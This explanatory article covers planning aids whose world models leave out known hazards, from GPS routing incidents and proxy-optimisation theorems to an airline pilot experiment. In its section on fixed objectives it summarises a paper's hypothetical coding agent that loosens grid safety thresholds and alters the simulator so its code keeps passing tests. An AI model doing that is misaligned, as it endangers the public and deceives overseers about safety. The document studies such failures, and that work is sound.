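# Planning Aids That Leave Out Known Threats: Incomplete Models in Safety-Critical Decisions

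## How a known threat comes to be missing from a planner's model

A planning aid is software that proposes a course of action, such as a route in a car navigation app or a change to a flight path. The planner is the program inside the aid that searches for a plan. The operator is the person who decides whether to accept, change or reject the plan.

A planner searches a model of the world, which describes the situations that can arise, the actions available in each, what each action changes and the penalty assigned to it. If a real hazard is missing from the model, the planner can recommend a route straight through it, and the recommendation will look like any other. Sometimes the hazard is missing because nobody thought of it, but quite often somebody knew about it and the information was never added to the model.

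### From model to plan

Pereira (2020), in *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models*, sets out the standard vocabulary. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. An action has preconditions (facts that must hold before anyone can take it) and effects, which add some facts and delete others. Taking an action in state S therefore produces a new state:

S′ = (S ∪ facts added) \ facts deleted

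The planner receives a list of possible actions, an initial state and a goal. These define a graph whose points are states and whose links are actions, and a plan is a path from the initial state to the goal. Where actions have weights, the planner returns a path with a low total weight, ideally the lowest.

A state in this scheme lists only the facts that are true, and any fact not on the list counts as false. Planning researchers call this the closed-world assumption. A road with no "closed" entry therefore counts as open, and the notation does not distinguish a road that somebody inspected yesterday and found open from a road about which nobody ever entered anything.

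Working systems follow the same outline. A request to Valhalla, an open-source routing service, contains the locations to visit, the name of a costing model and some options for it. The costing model is a set of rules that scores each stretch of road for a given kind of vehicle. The map supplies the roads, and live data on traffic or closures can update the road data.

Flight planning needs a much bigger model. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues describe the problem of revising an airliner's plan after take-off. The state includes the plane's position, weight and fuel consumption, the actual and forecast weather on every route it might take, the condition of possible landing airports, and similar information about other aircraft nearby. The only available moves are to change altitude, speed, route or destination. Constraints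 rule out some combinations (a plane must keep its distance from thunderstorm cells, and cannot land on a runway that is too short), and an evaluation function ranks the rest. Smith and colleagues kept a pilot in the decision because they expected any such model of a complex task to be incomplete.

The planner produces a plan, usually with a few figures such as time, distance or fuel. Those figures can reflect only what the model contains. If the model has no entry for mud, the route display cannot show it, and a driver cannot tell from the screen whether a road is dry or its surface was never recorded.

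### What counts as an omitted threat

An omitted threat is a real hazard that the model does not represent, or represents in a way that cannot affect the choice of plan.

*Domain Concretization from Examples* (Sharma, Medikeri and Zhang, 2020) gives an example of a hazard missing from a planner's model. A robot delivers parts from a 3D printer to a human worker. Freshly printed parts are hot, so a person who understands the job applies coolant before delivering them. In the complete model, coolant makes the part wet and stops it being hot. If "hot" is removed from the model, coolant only makes the part wet, which serves no purpose, so the shortest plan is to deliver the part immediately. The worker then receives a hot part, even though the planner searched correctly and every step of its plan is valid in the incomplete model.

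The second half of the definition covers hazards that are in the data but have no effect on the plan. According to HERE's *Truck routing*, the documentation for a commercial routing service, a request that leaves out the truck's parameters gets default values of zero or none. Many restrictions, including the maximum weight per axle, then "can't be avoided", although general bans on trucks still apply. The service may therefore send an overweight truck down a weak road even when the map holds the correct limit, because it treats the truck's weight as zero.

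Several other failures produce the same wreckage, so it is worth separating them. Take a truck that hits a low bridge.

- The model may hold a clearance of 4.5 metres for a bridge that really has 3.5. This is a wrong value. The planner did compare the truck's height with the bridge, and correcting one number repairs the plan.
- A camera or height sensor may have failed to report the bridge. Here the model has a place for the information, and the information did not arrive.
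- Somebody may have altered the clearance on purpose, which is an attack on the data and a matter for security.
- Or the model may have no clearance at all, in which case no comparison takes place and there is no number to correct. Only this last case is an omission.

*Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) similarly distinguishes five problems that a system must handle: human error, badly specified goals, cyberattack, explicitly incorrect models, and aspects of the world that the model does not cover. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) likewise sets deliberate attacks aside in its review of the harm that incomplete models cause.

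The categories are not perfectly distinct. HERE's default weight of zero is strictly a wrong value, but it belongs with the omissions because it switches off the weight comparison on every road, which has the same effect on route choice as leaving the hazard out of the map.

Sharma and colleagues stress the difference between leaving something out of a model and being uncertain about something the model includes. If the printer robot's model includes temperature but the robot cannot read it, the planner can assign a probability that the part is hot and plan accordingly. The usual mathematics for this, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), still requires a full list of the things that might be true. If temperature is not on that list, the planner cannot assign a probability to the part being hot.

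### Who knows about the threat

Omissions differ in who, if anyone, knows of the hazard, and this decides what anyone can do about them.

A planner's designers may know about a threat and still leave it out of a model. docs.rs' *valhalla-client 0.5.1*, the reference pages for a program that sends requests to the route planner Valhalla, lists a separate costing model for each kind of vehicle. The truck model uses the car rules and adds checks for truck access and for width, height and weight limits. Valhalla's designers therefore know that some roads cannot bear a heavy vehicle, but they left the truck checks out of the car model, presumably because a car rarely needs them. A truck driver who asks for a car route gets one planned without those checks.

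An organisation may hold the information somewhere the planner does not look. The unspecified truck is an example. The haulier can find out what its truck weighs per axle, and the map company has a limit on file for the road, but no request includes both facts.

The operator, or someone else on the spot, may be able to see a threat that is missing from the planner's model. The Swiss National Science Foundation article *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos* describes a hiking trail at Herisau where cars and delivery vans looking for a residential street keep ending up on steep gravel. The trail is closed to vehicles. Residents know this and have complained to the national broadcaster about the risky turning manoeuvres, and drivers could learn it from the signs.

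Finally, a threat may be missing from the model because nobody knew about it. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that locked onto the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. The problem was discovered only after the machine was on sale in Asia. An engineer may have worried about it earlier, but nothing in the account suggests so.

This section covers threats that the designer, the organisation or the operator knows about. Because the information exists, one can ask why it did not reach the planner's search and who could have carried it there. When nobody has imagined a hazard, there is no one to ask, and only general caution helps against it. An unimagined hazard can later become a known one. Hair on the floor was a known threat from the day of the first report, so the lack of a provision for it in any later vacuum cleaner was a less forgivable omission.

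The phrase "unknown unknowns" tends to obscure whether people already know about a threat that the planner's model leaves out. Dietterich uses it for whatever the system's model does not capture, and Sharma and colleagues use it for features the robot is unaware of. In the printer example, the heat is an unknown unknown for the planner even though the worker knows the part is hot.

### Why threats get left out

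Designers may leave a known threat out of a planner's model to keep the search manageable, because the planner's work grows quickly with the number of facts in the model. In one old puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy's *Circumscription* discusses a representation by Amarel that reduces every situation to three digits, which give the number of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The journey runs from 331 to 000, and there are at most 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states. Each added yes-or-no fact doubles that number. Including whether the boat leaks makes 64 states, including whether the oars are aboard makes 128, and twenty such facts bring the total above 33 million. Real planners have ways to avoid visiting every state, but designers are always under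 pressure to include fewer facts. Sharma and colleagues accept that such simplification has large computational advantages, but note that careless simplification produces models in which plans that fail in reality appear to work.

Models learned from data come under a second pressure. Dietterich summarises learning theory in a rough formula:

error rate ∝ model complexity / training data size

A more detailed model trained on the same data tends to be less accurate, so a designer can have a good reason to leave out a hazard even when computing time is unlimited.

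**Missing or stale data.** The best evidence on this comes from *Understanding “Death by GPS”* (Lin, Kuehl and colleagues, 2017), which collected news reports of 158 incidents in which a navigation device played a part in a crash, a stranding or other serious trouble. Coders could assign a technological cause in about 120 of them. Missing or incorrect road attributes were a cause in 64 of these, or 53%. The road's physical character, such as its surface or width, accounted for 30 of the 64, and clearance height for 17. Temporary blockages, the clearest instance of data going out of date, accounted for only 3.

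Only 5 incidents, by contrast, involved missing or incorrect geographic objects. Lin and colleagues infer that map companies add roads faster than they add the facts needed to route people along them safely. A planner can recommend a logging track only if the track is in its data, and it may well do so if the data omit the track's surface. One medical student from Quebec spent three days stranded in the snow on such a road.

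These figures come from English-language news, which may overrepresent fatal accidents, and they don't measure how often navigation goes wrong overall. The coders also put "missing" and "incorrect" in one category, so the 64 includes wrong values as well as omissions.

**A forecast treated as fact.** Suppose the forecast puts a line of storms well to the north of a plane's route. The model includes the storms but not the possibility that they will be somewhere else. The planner searches only the future in the forecast, so it does not penalize a route for being safe only if the forecast holds. Smith and colleagues wrote that the state should include measures of uncertainty about the forecast alongside the best guess, though the aid they tested with airline pilots treated its forecasts as fact.

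A known threat may be missing from a planner's model because it is hard to quantify. A planner needs a common scale to compare plans, and fuel and time are easy to put on one. Smith and colleagues found it difficult to describe the states and constraints of flight planning, and harder still to define the evaluation function, because safety, fuel, time and passenger comfort conflict and nobody could say exactly how human planners trade them off. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe the same problem for side effects whose units differ from those of the task. A designer who can't justify a conversion between, say, a passenger's fear and minutes of delay may leave the fear out of the model, which gives it a weight of zero.

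A model can lack a known threat because it is being used for a job its designer did not foresee. A road map that omits low bridges may be adequate for routing a hatchback, but the same map is dangerous when used to route a tall truck. Lin and colleagues found that missing or incorrect road attributes affected trucks significantly more than other vehicles, and that many of the incidents would not have happened if the routing had taken account of the vehicle. Saisubramanian and colleagues note more generally that systems often end up in settings unlike those in which they were trained and tested, and that designers find the difference hard to assess in advance.

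A planner's model can omit a known threat because nobody wrote down the requirement to avoid it. Dietterich imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to get to the airport as soon as possible. Taken literally, the command permits breaking the law and injuring pedestrians. The passenger would be appalled by this, but didn't rule it out because people normally leave such limits unstated. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a milder case. Designers have carefully tested a car for yielding to pedestrians and obeying traffic rules, but it drives through a puddle at speed and soaks the people on the pavement because no rule covered puddles.

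In one incident that Lin and colleagues collected, a Canadian couple chose the "shortest path" option on their navigation device and followed it onto a little-maintained road in rural Nevada. They were stranded there for 49 days, and the husband died. The route was the shortest, but the couple surely also wanted a road that other people used, which the option did not take into account.

Most omissions have more than one of these causes. A clearance height, for example, may be missing both because the data lacks it and because a designer thought the field unnecessary for cars.

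### The qualification problem

A designer cannot list everything that can go wrong. This is the qualification problem, which McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, explained with the example of crossing a river by rowboat. The crossing requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. A designer can keep adding conditions until the rule for using the boat is almost impossible to apply, "and yet anyone will still be able to think of additional" ones.

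He illustrates this with an exasperating listener who, when told the solution to the missionaries puzzle, objects that the boat might have a leak. When the puzzler rules out leaks, the listener objects that a sea monster might swim up the river and swallow the boat. Every repair to the statement of the problem leaves room for another objection.

McCarthy's remedy was to stop listing and state the rule with a gap in it: a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it. A second rule, which he called circumscription, then supplies the assumption that the only things preventing the crossing are those the known facts force one to accept. Write A for the known facts and P(x) for "x prevents the crossing". For any candidate list Φ of obstacles, circumscription asserts

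[A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x))] → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))

If the list Φ satisfies everything the facts require of the obstacles, and everything on Φ is an obstacle, then there are no obstacles outside Φ. When the facts include no obstacle, the empty list satisfies them, and we can conclude that nothing prevents the crossing. If we add the fact that a leak prevents the boat's use, the empty list no longer satisfies the facts, and we can no longer conclude that the boat is usable.

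In ordinary logic, a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. McCarthy thought sensible reasoning had to allow such reversals, but he acknowledged that a conclusion reached this way is correct only if the reasoner took all the relevant facts into account. A puzzle makes that true by convention, but at a real river crossing it is a conjecture, and he remarks that a cautious program might look for further facts before carrying out its plan.

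McCarthy doubted that assigning a small probability to each mishap would work instead. People settle on the normal reading of a situation before they consider sea monsters. They usually never list the possibilities that would need probabilities, and a hazard must be on that list before anyone can judge it unlikely.

Dietterich's later example is starting a car, which requires fuel, a charged battery, working components and no potato in the tailpipe. He pairs it with the ramification problem, which is that nobody can list all the consequences of an action either. He concludes that every AI system will have to act without a complete and correct model of the world. That seems right, and more computing power would not change it, because the difficulty is in listing all the requirements and consequences.

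The fact that no model is complete does not excuse a designer whose model lacked the low bridge. The qualification problem implies that every list of hazards omits some hazard, but not that there is a hazard no list could include. Clearance heights and axle weights can both be listed. Even McCarthy's leak goes into the model once someone mentions it, and the reasoning then takes it into account correctly.

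A designer who left out a known threat can have a good defence. Perhaps the data did not exist, or the hazard was too rare to justify the computing time. Adding one hazard may take little work, but adding a thousand takes a lot, so someone has to choose. Other people can check such a defence because it concerns a specific hazard and a specific budget. It easily justifies leaving out a potato in the tailpipe, but not a weight limit that the map company already has on file, for a truck whose owner can look up its axle load.

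## Why optimisation can steer a plan towards a threat it does not count

Leaving a threat out of a model does harm when the best plan depends on that threat. Suppose a driver can take route B, which takes 110 minutes, or route C, which is clear but takes 125. Route B crosses a ford, and the planner's model does not include floods. Let p be the probability of a flood at the ford, and suppose that driving into one causes damage and delay equivalent to 1,000 minutes.

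True average cost of B = 110 + 1,000p

True average cost of C = 125

Route C is therefore better once p exceeds 15/1,000, or 1.5%. The planner compares 110 with 125 and recommends B whatever p is. At p = 5%, B averages 160 minutes, but the screen still shows it as 15 minutes faster than C.

How much this matters beyond one valley depends on why B is quick. If the ford lies on the faster road by chance, the driver was unlucky. But if B is faster because it goes straight through the river while C goes round by a bridge, the planner will make the same mistake wherever a road builder faced the same choice.

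### Bad luck and selection

The difference grows as the planner compares more routes. Suppose the routes all take the same time to within about a minute, and each has an independent 10% chance of crossing a threat that the model omits.

If the threat is unrelated to travel time, the fastest route is as likely to cross it as any other. The driver meets the threat at the base rate of 10%, the same as if they had picked a route at random, however many routes the planner compares.

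Now suppose avoiding the threat adds 15 minutes, because clear routes have to go round the river. The planner then ranks any route through the water above every clear route, so it recommends a clear one only if every route it finds is clear. With n routes, the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

Optimisation can also steer a plan away from an uncounted threat if the threat occurs on slower routes. For example, if landslides happen on rough tracks that take 15 minutes longer, the planner recommends a rough track only when all n candidates are rough tracks, which has a probability of 0.1ⁿ.

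| Routes compared | Threat unrelated to travel time | Avoiding the threat adds 15 minutes | Threat lies on slower routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 10% | 41% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | practically 0 |
| 20 | 10% | 88% | practically 0 |

When avoiding the threat takes time, comparing more routes makes the driver worse off. Suppose an affected route carries a 5% chance of the 1,000-minute loss, or 50 minutes on average. Comparing ten routes instead of one cuts the average detour from 13.5 minutes to 5.2, but raises the average loss from 5 minutes to about 33.

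This is a case of Goodhart's law, which *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) quotes as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Mathematical studies of the law often treat the measure as the real goal plus an error, which for a route planner is the uncounted loss. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), selecting hard on the measure does not eventually lower the real goal if the error is independent of the goal and light-tailed, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare.

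This result can fail if the errors depend on the true values, even when the errors average zero at every level of true value. If options of middling value carry large random errors, while excellent and terrible options carry none, nearly all the highest-scoring options will be middling ones whose errors raised their scores.

Majka and El-Mhamdi have a different emphasis. In their analysis, dependence between goal and error does not change the nature of the effect when both are light-tailed, and their example of harmful over-optimisation needs a heavy-tailed error. The two results do not fit together easily, but a planner comparing ten roads is far from the extremes that tails describe, so it matters much more whether avoiding the threat takes time.

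### What happens to the attributes left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a general version of the problem, in which a person relies on a robot to improve the world but cannot list everything that matters.

- The world has L attributes that the person values, such as speed, comfort and safety from floods. More of each is always better, so true value U rises with every attribute. Each attribute i also has a lower bound bᵢ, the worst level it can reach.
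- The robot receives a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for everything the person cares about. It covers only J of the attributes, where J is less than L.
- A resource constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which states of the world are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so each improvement uses up part of a shared budget.

The robot changes the world bit by bit, always within the constraint, and pushes the proxy towards its highest possible value.

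**Theorem 1.** If this process settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower bound there.

To prove this, suppose the process has settled while one of the missing attributes is still above its lower bound. The robot could reduce that attribute slightly and spend the freed budget on one that the proxy covers. The proxy would then rise, so the process had not settled.

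In a small example, four attributes each start at 5, and true value is their sum. No attribute can go below 0, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The starting point uses this whole budget (4 × 25 = 100), and its true value of 20 is the highest possible. If the robot maximises a proxy equal to the sum of the first two attributes, it lowers the other two to 0 and raises the first two to √50, or about 7.07 each. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.14, while true value falls from 20 to 14.14.

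From a worse starting point, true value rises before it falls. If all four attributes start at 2, for a total of 8, the robot can raise the two that the proxy counts to 6.78 each without changing the others, which brings true value to 17.56. That uses up the budget, so the robot can then raise the proxy only by lowering the two attributes that the proxy ignores. This last stage adds 0.58 to the proxy but takes 3.42 off true value, and someone watching only the proxy would see improvement throughout.

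Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the same constraint to describe a system that recommends online content. Its designers count advertising revenue and engagement quality, but leave out content diversity and community well-being. In their calculation, true value rises at first and later falls below its starting level, whichever two attributes the designers count.

The final state in Theorem 1 need not be bad, since the person might care very little about the missing attributes. By Theorem 2, it must be bad if, for every level u, the set of states that are possible under the constraint and have a true value of at least u is compact. Informally, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or unacceptable.

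**Theorem 2.** The condition holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy and every level of true value, optimising the proxy ends at or below that level, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough.

The condition is enough because the robot can still raise its proxy score from the highest-scoring acceptable state, where "acceptable" means having a true value of at least u. Compactness guarantees that such a state exists. From there, the robot can gain a slightly higher score by giving up a little more of a missing attribute. The new state scores higher than any acceptable state, so it must be unacceptable, and the robot ends up there or in a state with a still higher score.

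*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example with two attributes, x and y. True value is x + y, the proxy counts only x, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. A robot that maximises the proxy starts at x = y = 3, where true value is 6. If y cannot go below 0, the robot finishes with both x and true value at about 4.25. If we change the example so that y can fall to −10, the robot gives up ten more units of y to raise x from about 4.25 to 4.32, and true value ends at about −5.7.

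### How well the theorems fit real planners

A route planner chooses among existing roads, so safety can fall only as far as the least safe road available. This limit matters because Theorem 2 guarantees disaster only if some missing attribute can fall far enough.

Neth objects that optimisation can leave the person slightly better off even when the compactness condition holds. If the two-attribute example starts at x = y = 2, with y bounded at 0, optimising x raises true value from 4 to about 4.25. Neth also objects that the condition excludes any measure of value with a worst possible level, although proxies can still fail when losses are limited. The flooded ford is an example. The driver can lose at most 1,000 minutes, so Theorem 2 does not apply, but route B is still a bad choice at p = 5%.

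Neth instead proposes checking whether the missing attributes are all at their minimum in the states where true value is highest. If they are not, an optimiser that drives them to the minimum must miss the best state. This check seems a better guide for planning. When the best route gives up some time for safety, as C does, a planner that counts only time can choose a worse one.

**Threats that do not trade off against cost.** In another of Neth's examples, true value is x + 2y, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5 and the proxy counts only y. For each unit of x it gives up, the robot can gain a unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so maximising the proxy also maximises true value.

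*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes two trains approaching a junction with two switches. The controllers give a score of 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if one of them turns, and 0 if both turn, because they would crash. The paper shows that a planner with just one of these four scores wrong can cause the crash, if it scores the crash at 1. If the model merely left crashes out, the omission would be harmless, because turning both trains would still count as the slowest option and the planner would send them straight on. The omission would lead to a crash only if turning both trains were the fastest option.

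Theorem 1 describes a process that runs until nothing more can be gained, but many planners stop well before that. Stopping early can help. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows in a calculation that when errors are prone to extreme values, narrowing the choice beyond roughly the top half of candidates can be counterproductive, even if the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the real goal. The effect is very weak when the errors follow a normal distribution.

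Cross and colleagues point to quantilizers, programs that pick at random from a top fraction of the options instead of taking the best one. In the ten-route example where avoiding the threat adds 15 minutes, picking at random from the fastest five gives a 20% chance of exposure, compared with 65% for always taking the fastest. The average detour rises from 5.2 minutes to 12, which a driver might reasonably find irritating. Road routing gets little accidental protection from bounded search, because standard shortest-path algorithms find the fastest route on the map.

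A designer can also set hard safety constraints, which forbid certain options before the planner compares the rest. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) recommends this for severe safety risks, with softer preferences such as style weighed afterwards. In the four-attribute case, a rule that neither of the missing attributes may fall below 4 raises the final true value from 14.14 to 19.66. The rule raises the lower bound on those attributes, but the robot still reduces them to that bound, so the designer needs to set it carefully.

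If the rule protects only one of the two attributes, true value ends at 16.96 and the other attribute still falls to 0. Each threat needs its own rule, and a designer who left floods out of the model presumably didn't write a rule for them either. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* also notes that filtering fails when no option passes, when the system cannot tell whether one does, or when it lacks the information to determine which constraints apply.

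Adding the missing attribute does not always fix the plan, because the proxy may still weight it wrongly. Cross and colleagues study proxies that cover every attribute and prefer more of each, but weigh them differently from people. They consider the states in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse. If people value one of those states at η or less, then at least one of these proxies leads an optimiser to an outcome that people also value at η or less.

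Suppose somebody adds floods at the ford to the model but puts the loss at 200 minutes instead of 1,000. The planner will then recommend C only when p exceeds 7.5%. At p = 5%, it calculates 120 minutes for B and 125 for C, so it still recommends B.

Cross and colleagues prove that bad proxies exist, but they state that their result does not establish how likely one is to arise. A designer who has thought about floods at all may well pick a sensible number.

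### Updating the objective along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The simpler one is to forbid the robot from changing any attribute that the proxy leaves out. Under that restriction, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true value, provided the proxy weighs the attributes it covers according to true value at the start. In the case that began with all four attributes at 2, the robot would stop at 17.56 and the decline would never begin. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is difficult because the robot has to leave alone a large set of attributes that nobody has listed for it.

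The other remedy is to revise the objective at regular intervals. Each time, the person checks the state of the world, then either gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off. This alone guarantees nothing, because a robot could still gain a little of one attribute while destroying a huge amount of another, and the only safe response would then be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces an attribute only if it uses what this frees to raise the proxy.

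The person also needs to know which attributes deserve attention now. For each attribute i, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define its sensitivity as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

An attribute's sensitivity is the extra true value gained per unit of budget spent on it. If the proxy covers the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, small improvements in the proxy provably also improve true value. This guarantee holds only near the current state, so the person must choose the proxy's attributes again before the robot has moved too far. Repeating this process can keep improving true value until the top J + 1 sensitivities are equal.

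Combining the two remedies works even better. At each step, the proxy covers only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the rest fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to the best possible state. In the sum-of-squares case, an attribute's sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ), so the lowest attribute is always the most sensitive. In one example, the attributes start at 8, 4, 4 and 2, for a total of 18, and each round runs to completion.

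| Round | Attributes the proxy covers | Result | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 and 2 | 5.83, 4, 4, 5.83 | 19.66 |
| 2 | one 5.83 and one 4 | 5, 5, 4, 5.83 | 19.83 |
| 3 | the remaining 5.83 and 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 |

The process reaches the optimum even though the proxy in each round covers at most two of the four attributes. Its success depends on a person who can see all four and knows how much each one matters.

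That requirement is hard to meet when threats are rare. Suppose a haulier reviews its routes after every twenty trips, and the ford on route B floods with probability 3%. Route B then averages 140 minutes, 15 more than route C. But there is a 54% chance that all twenty trips go well, and the haulier will then see that route B saved 15 minutes every time. The proofs also require the robot to change the world slowly compared with the person's reactions, whereas a lorry can enter a flood between reviews.

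A known threat is easier to deal with because nobody has to wait for a loss to reveal it. The person who knows about the ford can raise it at the first review if the haulier asks. Other methods try to get more from limited human input. For example, inverse reward design treats the stated objective as evidence of the intended one, and another method learns from reported side effects.

### Fixed objectives and more capable planners

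In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue more broadly that a sufficiently capable agent will tend to cause a catastrophe if it pursues a fixed consequentialist objective, meaning one that scores outcomes rather than actions. Rewarding a system for curing cancer is consequentialist, while training it to copy what people do is not. Their claim covers both objectives that a designer writes by hand and objectives that a system learns from data.

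Marklund and colleagues count a result as catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between two baselines, "contemporary value" and "primordial value". Contemporary value is the best average result from behaviour chosen with no knowledge of the world or of the designer's wishes. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. Primordial value is the best average result when a highly capable agent pursues an objective unrelated to what the designer wants. They assume that this is much worse, because the agent may rearrange the world for arbitrary ends.

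They then ask how much information about the designer's wishes an objective must contain to stay above the threshold. Their lower bound is

bits of information ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible worlds, with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the safety threshold and a figure slightly above primordial value. The formula divides by p because any one safe outcome the designer names may be unattainable, so the designer has to supply enough alternatives to cover the worlds where that outcome is unattainable.

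With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.01 and p at one in a million, the formula requires about 2.3 million bits, less than a third of a megabyte, so it does not by itself make a safe objective impractical. Marklund and colleagues get much larger totals by suggesting that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. Their practical conclusion depends heavily on those estimates.

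The proof also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. Marklund and colleagues call this a limitation and prove a second version in which an agent can generalise perfectly within known groups of similar outcomes. They expect the requirement to still be very large. For named road hazards, the original assumption is much too pessimistic, because one rule about floods covers every ford on the map.

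The main illustration is a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its objective rewards reducing outages and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the code keeps passing. This reduces outages but increases the danger of a catastrophic blackout. The danger here comes from the agent's competence, since an agent that acted at random would struggle to get a single change accepted.

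Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had already shown that optimising an incomplete objective can lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes. Marklund and colleagues consider it unclear whether such scenarios are easy to avoid, and try to answer that question with their information bound. They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law, that even an objective with very little information can yield more than contemporary value if a penalty keeps the agent close to harmless default behaviour. The proof shows that a suitable objective and amount of optimisation pressure exist, but does not show how to find them.

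The theory covers only objectives fixed in advance, so it does not refute the interactive remedy. Marklund and colleagues expect continual updating to do better, but leave open the question of when it would prevent a catastrophe. Like McCarthy, they think nobody can list every failure in advance, but they note that a designer can usually patch an objective against a failure once someone has identified it. For the ford, the patch is a map entry with a roughly correct penalty.

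## What operators do with a plan that looks complete

If a map leaves out a ford, the driver is the only protection against it until someone adds it. Designers of planning aids often rely on operators to catch such omissions. This works only if operators keep looking for problems after the aid displays a finished plan. Smith and colleagues tested whether airline pilots do.

### Thirty pilots and three versions of an aid

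The pilots used a program called the Flight Planning Testbed, which ran on a Macintosh with two colour monitors. One showed a map of the United States with the plane, its possible routes, and current and forecast weather. The other listed the legs of a route and compared up to four routes by arrival time, distance and remaining fuel. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) describes three versions of the program.

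- In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on navigation points, and the program worked out altitudes, fuel use and arrival time.
- The request version also let the pilot set limits on turbulence and precipitation, then ask for the shortest route within them.
- The automatic version had both of these tools, but it also displayed a suggested route at the start of each case, one with no forecast turbulence or precipitation. The pilot could accept it, keep the original route or work out another.

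Thirty male pilots from eight major airlines took part, averaging 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The researchers randomly assigned ten to each version of the program. Each session lasted three hours, and about half of that was training. The pilots then worked through the same four cases in the same order, thinking aloud. They all had access to the same weather data, so any difference between the groups beyond chance must come from how the program helped them plan.

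All three versions treated the forecast as fact, so the model left out the known threat that a storm might stray from its predicted path.

### A route between two storms

Smith and colleagues chose Case 3 because the program's automatic suggestion for it was poor. In it, a plane has just left Cheyenne for San Antonio, with thunderstorms scattered across its path. Some reach 43,000 feet, and the plane cannot climb above 33,000. According to the forecast, the storms will move north and slightly east and merge.

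When the limits were set at no turbulence and no precipitation, the program proposed an eastern route between two large storms. Summer thunderstorms in Texas are notoriously changeable, and these two could well have merged. The route also passed extremely close to the forecast position of an intense storm. When the limits allowed light turbulence and light precipitation, the program proposed a more sensible western route. The stricter limits led to the more dangerous suggestion because they excluded forecast rain on the route itself but did not account for storms just beside it.

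One of the ten pilots in the sketching group chose the eastern route, as did three of the ten in the request group and four of the ten in the automatic group. Smith and colleagues summarise this as one design causing four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan, but the comparison is between four people and one. On Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, a gap at least this large would occur about 30% of the time even if the design made no difference.

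An earlier count from the same experiment is another reason for caution, because it conflicts with the final one. Smith and McCoy (1991), in *Enroute Flight Planning*, reported on the experiment when it was nearly finished. By then, 4 of 10 pilots in the automatic group, 1 of 7 in the sketching group and 0 of 9 in the request group had chosen the poor route. Only one more pilot joined the request group, so its final count should have been at most 1, but it was 3. Either the researchers reclassified some routes or one of the counts is wrong.

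The figure for the automatic group stayed at four. In interviews afterwards, these pilots concluded that they had made a very poor choice. They evidently knew enough to reject the eastern route but did not apply that knowledge while planning.

### How a suggestion changes what pilots examine

Case 1 provides better statistical evidence, although nobody chose a bad route in it. The plane was flying from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago, and a line of thunderstorms blocked its way. All thirty pilots chose to pass north of the storms. Nine of the ten pilots in each of the request and automatic groups took the program's route, which turned south fairly close to the storms. Only two of the sketching pilots chose that route, and six stayed further north. A difference this large would occur by chance less than 0.4% of the time.

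The think-aloud records suggest a reason. A sketching pilot had to choose every leg of the route. At one navigation point he could continue east or start turning south towards the destination. He zoomed in on the map to decide, and saw how close the southern leg came to the forecast storm. Several pilots then wondered what would happen if the storm moved further than predicted. One said, "Let's take a look at how much further north we could go."

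Of the twenty pilots who could get a route from the program, eighteen looked at it on the national map and accepted it without examining it closely. Every sketching pilot displayed the jet routes, the network of airways from which a pilot would pick an alternative leg, but half of the automatic group never did. The program's suggestion spared pilots some tedious work, but doing that work had prompted the others to question the forecast.

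In Case 3, pilots also compared the routes unevenly. One pilot in the automatic group looked at the time and fuel figures for the suggested eastern route before he looked at any weather. He later sketched a western route and checked it for turbulence. The forecast showed moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet in the last third of the flight, so he rejected the western route and accepted the eastern one. In an interview afterwards, he said he would prefer the western route.

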